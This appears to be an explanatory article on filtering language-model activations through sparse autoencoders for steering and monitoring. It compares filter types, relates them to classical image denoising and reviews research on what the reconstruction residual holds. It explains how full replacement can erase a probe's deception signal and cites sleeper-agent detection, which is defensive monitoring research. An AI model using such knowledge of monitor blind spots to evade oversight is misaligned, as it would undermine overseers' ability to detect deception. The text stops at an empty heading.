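# Filtering a model's activations through a sparse autoencoder before steering or monitoring

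## Activations, dictionaries and the ways to filter with them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the activations, or internal states, of a larger one, usually a language model. It approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as a topic, a tone or a tendency to refuse. Directions don't match these concepts exactly, and the sum nearly always leaves out part of the activation.

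Most researchers use SAEs to interpret a model's activations. Some use them as filters, keeping the part of an activation that the SAE can express, or chosen pieces of that part, and then steering the model or training a monitor with what they kept. They do this because they think the rest is mostly noise, but it may include something a monitor needs, such as a faint trace of deception for which the SAE never learned a direction. The risk depends heavily on the filter. Several different operations are called SAE denoising, and at least one of them keeps the whole remainder.

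### Activations, steering vectors and probes

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token it holds a vector of numbers, the activation, written h. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, all layers work on one running vector per token, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, describe the stream as a shared channel. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each token separately. Both add their output to the stream:

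h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Later layers take this sum as input, so adding a vector to it at a middle layer can change what the model writes. If an experimenter instead replaces the stream at every position, the layers after that point receive only the replacement.

A steering vector v is a direction that someone adds to the activation, h + αv, where α sets the strength. The commonest recipe is the difference of class means. The experimenter collects activations from examples that show a behaviour and from examples that don't, averages each group, and subtracts:

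v = mean of h over positive examples − mean of h over negative examples

Whatever the two groups share on average cancels, so v contains only their differences, including accidental ones in the dataset. If the sycophantic examples happen to be longer, v also partly represents length. Filtering is supposed to remove this noise.

A linear probe uses the same activations for monitoring. It computes a score w·h + c from a learned weight vector w and a constant c, and classifies the input by whether the score passes a threshold. The probe margin, the gap between the average scores of the two classes, equals w·v, with v the difference of class means just defined. A filter that changes v therefore changes steering and monitoring together. Barez and colleagues caution that an accurate probe shows only that information is present in the activation, not that the model uses it. For an alarm that may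 be enough. They recount a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger appears in the input. A detector built from nothing more than a difference of means separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is the chance that a random triggered input scores higher than a random ordinary one.)

### The sparse autoencoder

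An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. In the standard form, which Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, lay out in detail, the encoder turns the activation into a long list of strengths a, and the decoder adds up directions in those proportions:

a = σ(Wh + c)

ĥ = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here W and c are the encoder's learned weights and constants (this c is a vector, unrelated to the probe's c), b is a constant vector, and σ is a simple nonlinear function that sets most strengths to zero. The directions dⱼ form the dictionary. A feature is one direction together with its strength on a given input, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Dictionaries are large. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used an SAE with 131,072 features for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta.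 That is 32 times the number of dimensions in the activation. SAEs from that collection keep about 50 features active on any one token.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (penalty on active features)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second pushes the SAE to use few features; without it, the network could copy its input without separating it into features. A larger λ gives sparser features and a worse reconstruction. Ideally the penalty would count the active features, but a count has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimise it. Early SAEs therefore penalised the sum of the strengths (the L1 norm). This causes shrinkage, where the SAE underestimates the strength of every feature because lower strengths reduce the penalty. Two later designs largely avoid this. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others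 to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and leaves strengths above it unchanged.

Neither term of the loss refers to any task. The first term measures only squared length, so adding a direction to the dictionary reduces the loss very little if that direction is short or appears rarely in the training text. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations that the training objective does not teach an SAE which features matter for a concept.

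What the decoder misses is the unexplained residual, e = h − ĥ. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, made it an object of study in its own right. It has nothing to do with the residual stream beyond the unlucky overlap of names. Two numbers describe how an SAE performs. L0 is the average number of active features per activation. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the size of the residual relative to the spread of the activations:

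FVU = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² ÷ average of ‖h − mean of h‖²

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the SAE does no better than guessing the mean every time.

### The filters in formulas

Suppose someone picks a set S of features to care about. Let p be the sum of aⱼdⱼ over the features in S, and q the same sum over all the others. Every activation then splits exactly into four parts:

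h = b + p + q + e

The filters differ in which parts they keep.

Full replacement puts ĥ = b + p + q in place of h and so discards e. Selective filtering goes further and rebuilds the vector from the chosen features only, b + p, which discards q as well. An error-restoring edit changes the strengths of the features in S, decodes, and then adds e back. If the change is to multiply those strengths by a number m, the decoder returns b + mp + q, and restoring the residual gives

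b + mp + q + e = h + (m − 1)p

In this identity, the result is the original activation plus extra copies of the chosen features. All other features and the unexplained residual e are unchanged. With m = 1 the edit does nothing, and with m = 0 it only subtracts p. The SAE's reconstruction quality does not appear in the formula, because adding e restores whatever the decoder got wrong.

Each of these operations can run live or offline. A live filter acts inside the model while it generates text, and the later layers compute on its output. Engels and colleagues use live full replacement as a test, replacing h with ĥ and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) sets the strength of selected features by hand and passes the decoded vector to the next component, optionally restoring the residual. The method is a pure edit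 if the residual is restored and a lossy filter otherwise, so a reader comparing results needs to know which version was used. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, always restore the residual. They compute e, fix one feature's strength at a value α, decode, and add e. The identity, adapted to this case, reduces the procedure to h + (α − a)d, where a is the feature's natural strength and d its direction. Researchers call this clamping. It differs from ordinary steering along d only in that it adds less of d when the feature is already active. *AxBench* (2025), a steering benchmark, compared the two directly and found clamping worse on average.

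An offline filter acts on stored activations, before anyone computes a vector or trains a probe. The running model's activations change only when someone adds the finished vector to them. Selective filtering is common offline. A baseline called SAE-CAA, in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), takes the difference between the two classes' mean feature strengths, keeps the few largest and the few most negative entries, zeroes the rest, and decodes the result into a steering vector. The SAE baseline in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, is less selective. It drops features that fire too rarely or fail a test of activity in both classes, and keeps all the others. In both methods, the vector includes neither q nor e.

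Zhao and colleagues also work offline, but their method, SDCV, is an error-restoring edit. They score each feature by the gap between its class means divided by the summed variances of the two classes, take the top-scoring features as S, multiply their strengths by m, and restore the residual. Only then do they compute the difference of means or fit the probe. Averaging the identity over both classes gives the resulting steering vector:

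new v = v + (m − 1)v(S)

where v(S) is the vector that selective filtering with the same S would have produced. So SDCV blends the raw vector with the selectively filtered one. The authors tried values of m from 10 to 100, at which the blend leans strongly towards v(S), and once the vector has a fixed overall length everything outside S becomes faint. That is dilution, though, and not removal. If the new vector steers better, the gain shows that the features in S deserved more weight. It can't show that the residual was noise, because the residual is still in the vector.

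The phrase "nothing outside S" refers to terms in the sum, not to directions in space. Dictionary directions must overlap because there are far more of them than dimensions, so extra copies of p will shift the score of any probe whose weights overlap with p, including probes for unrelated properties.

### A worked example

For example, an activation might have three numbers, h = (3, 1, 0.5), and an SAE's dictionary might have directions for the first two axes only. If the SAE measures both strengths correctly and b is zero, the reconstruction is ĥ = (3, 1, 0) and the residual is e = (0, 0, 0.5). The squared length of h is 9 + 1 + 0.25 = 10.25, and the reconstruction loses 0.25, or 2.4%, so the SAE looks very accurate by this measure.

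Let S contain only the feature on the second axis, and let m = 4.

| Filter | Formula | Result | Score of a probe on the third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | h | (3, 1, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Full replacement | b + p + q | (3, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Selective filtering | b + p | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Error-restoring edit | h + (m − 1)p | (3, 4, 0.5) | 0.5 |

Suppose the third axis carries the property that a safety monitor is meant to detect. Its value is +0.5 when the model is deceiving and −0.5 when it is honest, and the other two numbers stay the same. On raw activations the probe margin is 1. After full replacement both cases become (3, 1, 0), so the margin is 0. Retraining the probe on filtered data or using a more complex classifier doesn't help, because the two inputs are now identical.

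The example is rigged, of course, in that the whole signal sits on the axis the dictionary lacks. A property spread evenly over the second and third axes would keep half its margin. In general, the margin that a fixed probe loses to full replacement is

w·(mean of e over positive examples − mean of e over negative examples)

which anyone with labelled data can compute. FVU can't stand in for it. FVU averages over all directions and all text, while the lost margin concerns one direction and the difference between two classes. A large residual that looks the same in both classes costs this margin nothing, and a tiny one that differs between them can cost everything.

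The same numbers illustrate the dilution in SDCV. Let the raw steering vector be (0, 1, 1). Full replacement turns it into (0, 1, 0). An error-restoring edit on the second axis with m = 10 turns it into (0, 10, 1). After scaling to unit length, this edit shrinks the third component from 0.71 to about 0.10 but does not remove it.

### Why "projection" is a loose word

An SAE does not project an activation onto its features in the linear-algebra sense, though people often describe it that way. A projection is a linear map that gives the same result applied twice as applied once, a property called idempotence. It keeps one fixed subspace and discards another, whatever the input.

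A linear projection onto the span of the dictionary would usually leave h unchanged, because the dictionary, with 32 directions for every dimension, almost certainly spans the whole space. The filtering comes from the encoder, which allows only a few features to be active at a time. Suppose the SAE in the worked example also has a direction for the third axis, but is a TopK SAE with k = 2. It still turns (3, 1, 0.5) into (3, 1, 0), because it keeps only the two largest entries, but it turns (0.2, 1, 0.5) into (0, 1, 0.5). Whether the third axis is kept depends on the rest of the activation, so a monitor that relies on it would work on only some tokens.

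*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) describes exactly how an SAE transforms activations. The space of activations divides into regions, one for each set of active features. Inside a region the SAE is an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), and in TopK and JumpReLU designs the output jumps at the borders. The paper also derives the most accurate piecewise affine map, which, unlike an SAE, performs a true projection inside each region, onto the directions in which the local data vary most. An SAE is less accurate because it uses one shared dictionary everywhere, which lets a feature keep the same meaning across inputs.

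A sparse autoencoder does perform a projection, but on the list of strengths rather than in activation space. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual nonlinear functions σ move the encoder's raw output to the nearest point of an allowed set. For ReLU, which zeroes negative values, this set is all lists without negative entries, and for TopK it is all such lists with at most k nonzero entries. The decoder then maps the chosen point back to activation space, but the result is not guaranteed to be the nearest available reconstruction of h.

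Idempotence is not guaranteed either. Within one region, filtering is idempotent only if the encoder recovers exactly the strengths that the decoder just used, and the training loss does not enforce this. In the earlier example of a two-direction dictionary, imagine that the encoder subtracts 0.2 from each strength, a crude form of shrinkage. One pass turns (3, 1, 0.5) into (2.8, 0.8, 0), a second gives (2.6, 0.6, 0), and after five passes the second feature's strength reaches zero. *Encoder-Decoder Manifold Alignment for Idempotent Generation* (2026) describes this kind of progressive drift under repeated encoding, though it concerns autoencoders in general and not those for language models. The drift matters in practice when a monitor filters activations that a steering method has already filtered.

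Nonlinearity also makes the order of operations matter offline. In the TopK example, the two filtered activations (3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0.5) average to (1.5, 1, 0.25). Averaging the raw activations first and then filtering gives (1.6, 1, 0), which loses the third axis. Encoding every example and then subtracting the class means is therefore a different filter from running a finished steering vector through the SAE.

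## Dictionary denoising in signal processing and how far the comparison holds

The word "denoising" comes from signal processing, where engineers have cleaned up images with sparse sums of directions since the 1990s. The mathematics is close to that of a sparse autoencoder, but the classical methods start from a known noise size, and nobody knows the size of the noise in activations.

### Noise of known size

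The classical problem assumes that a measurement y is a clean signal x with random noise on top:

y = x + noise

In the usual version, each entry of the noise is drawn independently from a Gaussian (bell curve) with mean zero and known standard deviation σ. For cameras, this assumption has a physical basis. Lebrun, Colom and colleagues explain in *Secrets of image denoising cuisine* that each pixel counts photons, and that the count fluctuates even when the scene and the light stay the same. Heat and electronics add more noise. You can check this by averaging 16 short exposures of a still scene. The noise falls to about a quarter, because averaging m images divides it by √m. Software can also estimate σ from a single photograph.

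Sparse methods separate x from the noise by changing coordinates. In a suitable basis, such as wavelets (short waves of different widths and positions), a typical image has a few large coefficients and many tiny ones. White noise has the same σ in every coefficient if the basis directions are perpendicular and of unit length. Large coefficients are then mostly signal and small ones mostly noise, so the engineer sets the small ones to zero and transforms back.

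Hard thresholding keeps a coefficient unchanged if its size exceeds a threshold t, and deletes it otherwise. Soft thresholding also moves the survivors towards zero by t. The statisticians David Donoho and Iain Johnstone proposed a "universal" threshold for n coefficients:

t = σ√(2 ln n)

This threshold is roughly the largest value to expect among n draws of pure noise. For n = 256 and σ = 1 it is about 3.33, and if all 256 coefficients are pure noise, there is about an 80% chance that none exceeds it in magnitude. Hard thresholding leaves a coefficient of 10 unchanged, while soft thresholding reduces it to 6.67. A real component of size 2 is usually set to zero, because the noise would have to raise it by more than 1.33 to keep it, which happens about 9% of the time.

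Thresholding works better when the signal is concentrated in a few large coefficients than when it is spread over many small ones. Suppose x has four coefficients of size 10 and 252 zeros, so that its squared length is 400. The raw data have an expected squared error of 256, one unit per coefficient. Hard thresholding cuts that to about 7. Soft thresholding cuts it only to about 48, because it takes 3.33 off each of the four large coefficients. If the same squared length is spread over 100 coefficients of size 2, hard thresholding deletes most of them and raises the expected error to about 396, worse than leaving the data alone. Thresholding would do just as badly with a behaviour that shifts many features slightly.

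An SAE encoder contains the same operation. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) shows that JumpReLU is hard thresholding and ReLU with an offset is soft thresholding, both restricted to positive values. The shrinkage in early SAEs is the same effect as the drop from 10 to 6.67. However, Donoho and Johnstone calculate the threshold t from the noise level σ, whereas an SAE learns its thresholds, or is given a fixed k, to balance accuracy against sparsity, without measuring the noise.

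### Learning the dictionary from the image

Wavelets are a fixed, hand-designed basis. The closest precursor to SAE filtering instead learns its directions from data, usually more of them than there are dimensions. Elad and Aharon (2006), in *Image Denoising Via Sparse and Redundant Representations Over Learned Dictionaries*, built such a denoiser on the K-SVD algorithm. Its most successful form works on a single noisy image.

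1. Cut the image into overlapping patches of 8 × 8 pixels, each a vector of 64 numbers. Start with a dictionary of 256 patterns, called atoms, made from cosine waves.
2. Code each patch sparsely. The coder takes the atom that best matches the patch, fits it, looks at what remains, takes the atom that best matches the remainder, refits all the chosen atoms together, and continues. It stops when the squared length of the remainder falls to about 64σ², the expected squared length of the noise in 64 pixels. (With σ = 20 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, that is 25,600. In practice the limit is slightly looser, by a constant that Elad and Aharon set by experiment.)
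3. Update the dictionary, one atom at a time. Gather the patches that use the atom, subtract what all the other atoms contribute to them, and replace the atom with the single direction that best fits what is left. A singular value decomposition finds that direction, hence the name. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times.
4. Put the denoised patches back and average them where they overlap, mixing in the original noisy image with weight 30/σ.

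The mixing in step 4 has a direct counterpart in SAE filters. Away from the image's border, each pixel lies in 64 patches, so with σ = 20 the noisy original has a weight of 1.5 against 64 for the denoised patches, or about 2%. The algorithm therefore puts back a little of what it removed, and more when the noise is weak.

Elad and Aharon scored the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure in decibels (dB) of how close the output is to the clean image. Their method averaged 34.86 dB, against 34.62 for a leading wavelet method and 34.45 for the cosine dictionary without learning. These averages exclude the strongest noise levels, where their method scored below the wavelet method. A dictionary trained on 100,000 patches from other, clean photographs did no better than the cosine dictionary.

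Training on a noisy image can produce clean atoms because edges and textures recur across patches, while the noise is different in each one. An atom therefore reduces the total error more when it fits a direction that many patches share than when it fits the noise in a single patch. The stopping rule also helps, because the coder stops adding atoms once the remainder is no larger than the expected noise.

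*Image denoising via K-SVD with primal-dual active set algorithm* (Xiao, Wen and Yan, 2020) shows how much denoising depends on using the right number of atoms. They gave every patch a fixed number of atoms, much as a TopK SAE does for activations, and searched for the best number at each noise level by comparing each output with the clean image. The best number was 20 at σ = 15 and only 2 at σ = 50. The sparse coding algorithm also mattered. Within the same K-SVD framework at σ = 50, theirs averaged 23.56 dB over nine images, compared with 19.88 dB for the standard algorithm, which adds one atom at a time.

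K-SVD led the field only briefly. In *Deep K-SVD Denoising*, Scetbon, Elad and Milanfar (2019) list the methods that overtook it, ending with neural networks trained on pairs of noisy and clean images. They rebuilt K-SVD as a network and trained it on such pairs, which improved it substantially, though it still trailed the best networks. They also note that the original algorithm is hard to run repeatedly, because the coder's stopping rule depends on how much noise is in each patch, and that is unknown after the first pass.

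### Inspecting the removed part

In classical denoising the discarded remainder is supposed to be noise, and researchers in that field check whether it is. Buades, Coll and Morel (2010), in *Image Denoising Methods. A New Nonlocal Principle*, define the method noise of a denoiser F on an image u as the difference between input and output:

method noise = u − F(u)

The image u need not be noisy. Buades and his coauthors ran denoisers on photographs with too little noise for a viewer to notice, and displayed the difference between each photograph and its denoised version as a picture. If the difference looks like white noise, the denoiser has left the scene intact, but any outlines visible in it are parts of the scene that the denoiser removed.

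For simple filters, they could calculate the method noise. Blurring an image with a Gaussian of width s gives a method noise of about −s²Δu, where Δu is the Laplacian, a measure of how sharply brightness bends at each point. The Laplacian is close to zero in smooth areas and large at edges and in textures, so blurring destroys edges and textures. A filter that averages only along the direction of an edge preserves straight edges but damages curved ones. They attribute the general problem to these methods' assumption that the image is smooth and the noise oscillates, when fine details also oscillate.

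In one comparison, they tuned four filters so that each removed exactly as much energy as they had added in noise. The outputs still differed because the filters removed that energy from different places. FVU also measures only an amount, so two filters with the same FVU can produce different outputs.

An SAE's method noise is the unexplained residual, e = h − ĥ. A researcher can inspect it without a theory of noise by training a probe on e alone or by testing whether e can be predicted from h. Success at either is evidence of structure. Researchers have found a good deal of structure in SAE residuals, which the next section describes.

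A related habit is to feed the removed part back. Buades and colleagues mention that newer methods try to recover lost information from it. The simplest scheme denoises the remainder and adds the result to the first output:

x₂ = x₁ + F(y − x₁), where x₁ = F(y)

If the denoiser F multiplies everything by 0.8, it turns a value of 10 into 8 and leaves a remainder of 2. A second pass recovers 1.6 from that remainder, for a total of 9.6, but it also brings back some noise. Yaniv Romano and Michael Elad later proposed a variant called boosting, which adds the previous output x₁ to the noisy input y, denoises the sum, and subtracts x₁, giving F(y + x₁) − x₁. The denoiser's input then has a stronger signal relative to the noise.

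Neither scheme helps every filter. For example, soft thresholding each coefficient at 3.33 turns 10 into 6.67 and leaves a remainder of 3.33, which a second pass sets to zero. Boosting gives 13.34 − 6.67, which is also 6.67. Neither scheme restores the deleted component of size 2.

A second pass, which runs the SAE on what the first pass left out, could at least help distinguish a component dropped because k was too small from one the SAE has no direction for. The earlier TopK SAE with k = 2 dropped the 0.5 from (3, 1, 0.5) only because it had no room for a third feature, so it returns the remainder (0, 0, 0.5) in full on a second pass. An SAE with no direction for the third axis returns nothing, however many times it runs. On a real model, the result would need careful interpretation, because the encoder was trained on whole activations and a residual is out of distribution for it. An error-restoring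 edit is not boosting, because it doesn't filter e a second time.

### Where the comparison breaks

Activations have no known source of additive noise. Running a language model 16 times on the same text gives the same activation h each time, apart from rounding in the arithmetic, and the SAE leaves the same residual e. Averaging the 16 residuals therefore gives e, whereas averaging camera noise over 16 photos would give something close to zero. The model computes everything in h from its input. Some of it may be useless to the later layers, but that has to be shown case by case.

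A noise model does appear in one derivation of the SAE, which Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, build on. Assume that an activation is a sparse sum of dictionary directions plus Gaussian noise of size σ, and that the probability of a list of strengths a falls off as exp(−κR(a)), where R is the sparsity penalty and κ sets how steeply. The most probable strengths are then those that minimise

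‖h − ĥ‖² ÷ (2σ²) + κR(a)

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the ordinary SAE loss with λ = 2σ²κ, so the sparsity weight λ contains an assumed noise level. In practice, researchers set λ to get the number of active features they want, without measuring σ. The derivation shows that SAE training would be sensible if the residual were Gaussian noise, but it isn't evidence that the residual is. Zhu and colleagues also write the activation as a sum of concepts and a remainder. They describe the remainder as approximation error together with context-specific variation that the chosen concepts don't explain, so it includes content as well as error.

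Activations also have no clean original. Engineers compare a denoiser's output with the clean signal x, so a denoiser that returned the noisy signal y unchanged would fail. SAE training compares the output with the activation h itself, so a filter that changed nothing would get the best possible score. Every part of the reconstruction error e is a mistake by the SAE's own loss, and calling it "removed noise" afterwards reverses the standard by which the SAE learned. Without a clean original, researchers also can't train on pairs of noisy and clean activations or choose the number of active features as Xiao and his coauthors did. They can measure performance on a task instead, but this only tests for content that matters to that task.

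Without σ, there is also no principled point at which to stop adding atoms. *Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation* (Razaviyayn, Tseng and Luo, 2015) treats the case of known noise as a separate problem, that of finding the sparsest code whose error stays below a given level. K-SVD denoising uses the same idea, so a complicated patch gets more atoms than a plain one, and the remainder in both is about the size of the noise. A TopK SAE with k = 50 gives every token 50 features, so the size of the remainder varies with the token's activation.

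The SAE encoder's shortcuts differ from K-SVD's only in degree. K-SVD is also an approximation, since Razaviyayn and colleagues proved that finding the best dictionary is NP-hard even when it has only two atoms and each signal may use just one. But after choosing each atom, K-SVD's coder refits the strengths and uses the remainder to choose the next. An SAE encoder computes all strengths in a single pass, which Zhu and colleagues show amounts to the first step of an iterative sparse-coding algorithm, started from zero, with learned weights in place of the exact ones.

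A one-pass encoder can reconstruct an activation badly when dictionary directions overlap. Suppose a dictionary contains (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the activation is exactly (1, 0). A step-by-step coder picks the matching direction and stops because nothing remains. A one-pass encoder that scores each direction by its dot product with the activation gets 1 and 0.8. With a hard threshold of 0.5, it keeps both, and the reconstruction is (1.64, 0.48). The residual has length 0.8, although the dictionary could express the activation perfectly. Training adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce such errors, but some remain, a loss that Mencattini and colleagues call the amortization gap. Part of e therefore comes from the encoder's error rather than from noise or content that the dictionary lacks.

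An SAE learns its dictionary from the same kind of data that it later filters, which is not in itself a flaw. K-SVD did best when it learned from the image it was cleaning. This worked because image noise doesn't recur and the stopping rule limits how closely the coder fits each patch. Activations don't offer the same protection, because an SAE can learn a direction for any pattern that recurs often and strongly enough, whether or not anyone wants it. An SAE therefore mostly separates common patterns from rare ones, rather than signal from noise as a denoiser should.

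The additive model does fit one quantity quite well, a steering vector computed from few examples. A difference of class means differs by a random error from the value that unlimited data would give. If activations have standard deviation s along some direction, then with N examples in each class the error along it is about s√(2/N). For s = 1, that is 0.2 with 50 examples per class and 0.02 with 5,000. As with noise in photographs, the source of this error is known, its size can be estimated, and averaging reduces it. An engineer could set a threshold from the estimated size. Full replacement isn't designed to remove this error. It filters each example separately and keeps the accidental differences between the two samples wherever the dictionary can express them. Collecting more examples reduces the error in every direction without discarding anything.

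### Two meanings of noise

Much of the confusion about SAE denoising comes from using "noise" for two different things. In signal processing, noise is a structureless disturbance, and people who discard the unexplained residual e assume it is roughly that. The word can also mean nuisance content, which is real information about the text that is unrelated to the behaviour of interest, such as its topic, length, language or formatting.

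Nuisance content of this sort is probably well represented in the dictionary, because the training loss rewards directions that explain a lot of variance in ordinary text, and topic and formatting do. The features that Zhu and colleagues cite from earlier SAE work include one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for Hebrew script. That the dictionary covers nuisance content well is inferred from the loss and such examples rather than measured, and a particular nuisance could still fall partly outside a particular dictionary.

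If it holds, full replacement keeps the nuisance. Suppose that someone wants a steering vector for refusal, and that most of the refusal examples happen to be in Hebrew while the others are in English. Let the first axis stand for the script and the second for the part of refusal that the dictionary can express. The third axis is a further part of refusal for which the dictionary has no direction. The raw difference of means is (2, 1, 0.5) and the ideal vector would be (0, 1, 0.5). Cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, shows how close each filter comes:

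| Filter | Steering vector | Cosine with the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 0.5) | 0.49 |
| Full replacement | (2, 1, 0) | 0.40 |
| Selective filtering, second axis only | (0, 1, 0) | 0.89 |
| Error-restoring edit, second axis, m = 10 | (2, 10, 0.5) | 0.90 |

Full replacement makes the vector worse here because it keeps the script and deletes part of the refusal signal. The numbers are invented, and different ones could favor full replacement. If the third axis were junk and the ideal vector were (0, 1, 0), full replacement would raise the cosine from 0.44 to 0.45. The gain is small because most of the unwanted signal is on the first axis, which the reconstruction reproduces accurately.

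The two filters that help do so because someone chose the refusal feature and left out the script feature. The SAE doesn't provide the information needed for that choice. The class labels aren't enough here either, because script separates the two groups of examples even better than refusal does, so a rule that picks the features with the largest gap between classes would pick script. Someone has to read the features and recognise that script is a nuisance, or collect examples in which the language doesn't vary with the behaviour. With such examples, script would cancel in the raw difference of means, and no filter would be needed to remove it.

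## What the reconstruction leaves out

The SAE computes ĥ from h, so the unexplained residual e is also a fixed function of h, and a complicated enough predictor could always reproduce it. Engels and colleagues measured how much of it a linear predictor could reproduce and were surprised by the result.

### Predicting the residual from the activation

They used public SAEs for two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and for Llama 3.1 8B, from collections called Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. From 300 passages of text they took about 247,000 activations, fitted a matrix B (and a constant) on 150,000 of them so that Bh came as close as possible to e, and measured the fit on the rest. This splits the residual in two:

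e = Bh (the linear part) + what Bh misses (the nonlinear part)

Their summary is that a linear map predicts about half of the residual vector and that a linear probe predicts over 90% of its norm, or length. The R², the share of variance that a prediction accounts for, ranged from 15% to 72% for the vector, depending on the SAE, and from 70% to 95% for its squared length. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a review of the field, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) caution that the vector's R² is an unweighted average over dimensions, so it isn't exactly the share of the residual's total variance.

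A residual that is predictable from h may still be impossible to recover from ĥ. In the first worked example, the residual was the third axis of h. A matrix that copies that axis predicts the residual perfectly, so all of it is linear. But the matrix takes h as its input, and full replacement leaves only ĥ, which lacks that axis.

Larger dictionaries leave a smaller residual, and a smaller share of it is linear. The same is true of SAEs with more active features. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew with L0 held fixed, so the extra features reduced only the linear part. (In some other layers the nonlinear part fell a little too.) For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the review quotes the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted:

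FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × (number of features)^−0.317

By this formula, a dictionary of 16,384 features misses about 31% of the variance, and one 64 times larger misses about 22%. The limit of 18.6% is an extrapolation beyond the sizes that anyone trained. Large SAEs also reconstruct mostly the same tokens badly as small ones do, so a filter will tend to stay weak on those tokens even with a larger dictionary.

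### What the two parts contain

The test on the residual's length is a way to look for missing features. Suppose a vector is a sum of perpendicular directions, each either off or on at a fixed strength. With two directions of strengths 3 and 1, the squared length is 10 when both are on, and 9 or 1 when only one is. A linear probe with weights (3, 1) returns exactly these values. So if a linear probe predicts a vector's squared length well, the vector is plausibly a sum of such features. Linear probes predicted squared length almost perfectly for whole activations, well for the linear part of the residual, and notably worse for the nonlinear part.

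Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of the reconstruction error separately. The differences were modest. The SAE trained on the linear part missed 54% of that part's variance, compared with 59% for the nonlinear part, and a language model found the linear part's features about five percentage points easier to explain. Both parts mattered to the model, because adding either one back to the reconstruction recovered lost predictive performance roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part perhaps recovered slightly more than expected.

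To explain the pattern, they propose that the residual has three ingredients:

e = features the SAE hasn't learned + a dense component + errors the SAE introduces

"Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" proposes that the residual has three ingredients: features the SAE has not learned, a dense component that is not a sparse sum of directions, and errors the SAE introduces. The part of the residual that can be predicted linearly from the activation would consist mostly of the first two, and the nonlinear part mostly of the third. The paper tests its method on artificial activations made from SAE reconstructions, whose true features are known, with measured amounts of random noise added before or after the SAE. The estimates of the dense component and the introduced error correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90. The same test failed on sums of random vectors, so the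 method depends on how closely the artificial data resemble real activations. Nobody has confirmed the three-part model by separating the ingredients in a trained network.

### Rare and weak features

The simplest reason for a feature to end up in the residual is that the SAE lowers its loss more by learning other features instead. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, calculate this for a feature that appears on a fraction p of tokens, always with strength 1. Leaving the feature out adds p to the reconstruction error. Learning it replaces that error with a sparsity penalty of λp, which lowers the loss by p(1 − λ). If all features are like this, an SAE with N directions minimises its loss by learning the N most frequent ones, and everything rarer stays in e.

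The reconstruction also omits weak features, for a similar reason. If the penalty counts active features and the directions don't overlap, switching on a feature of strength s reduces the squared error by s² and adds λ to the loss. The total loss therefore falls only when s is greater than √λ. With λ = 0.09, any feature weaker than 0.3 stays in the residual, even if the dictionary has a direction for it.

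Shi and colleagues describe a test in which Korznikov and colleagues ran SAEs on data with known features. The data combined 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, some far more frequent than others. SAEs with 3,200 features explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequent. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites Anthropic's 2024 finding that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but that an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them.

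### Shrinkage

The reconstruction can also omit part of a feature that the SAE has learned, because an L1 penalty shrinks feature strengths. For a feature of true strength s, the SAE minimises (s − a)² + λa, so the best strength a is s − λ/2, or zero if s is smaller than λ/2. The missing part goes into the residual. More generally, strengths can be wrong because the loss compares the reconstruction with the activation and never compares the strengths with their true values. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that the difference between these two comparisons vanishes when features are extremely sparse, and that SAEs generally fail to recover the true features when they are not.

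How much shrinkage remains in newer designs depends on how you measure it. Engels and colleagues found that Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby looked for the single number that, when multiplied by every reconstruction, best matches them to the activations. It was close to 1 for both Gemma Scope and their own SAEs, meaning almost no shrinkage. The two findings are compatible because a reconstruction can get every strength right and still be 10% shorter if it leaves out a part of the activation. This happens when the missing part is at right angles to the rest and makes up 19% of the activation's squared length, since √0.81 = 0.9.

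Shrinkage doesn't explain why the residual is so predictable. If an SAE only shrank an activation h to 0.9h, the residual would be 0.1h. A linear map would predict that residual perfectly, but the prediction would point in the same direction as h, with a cosine of 1. Engels and colleagues measured a cosine of about 0.5.

### Absorption

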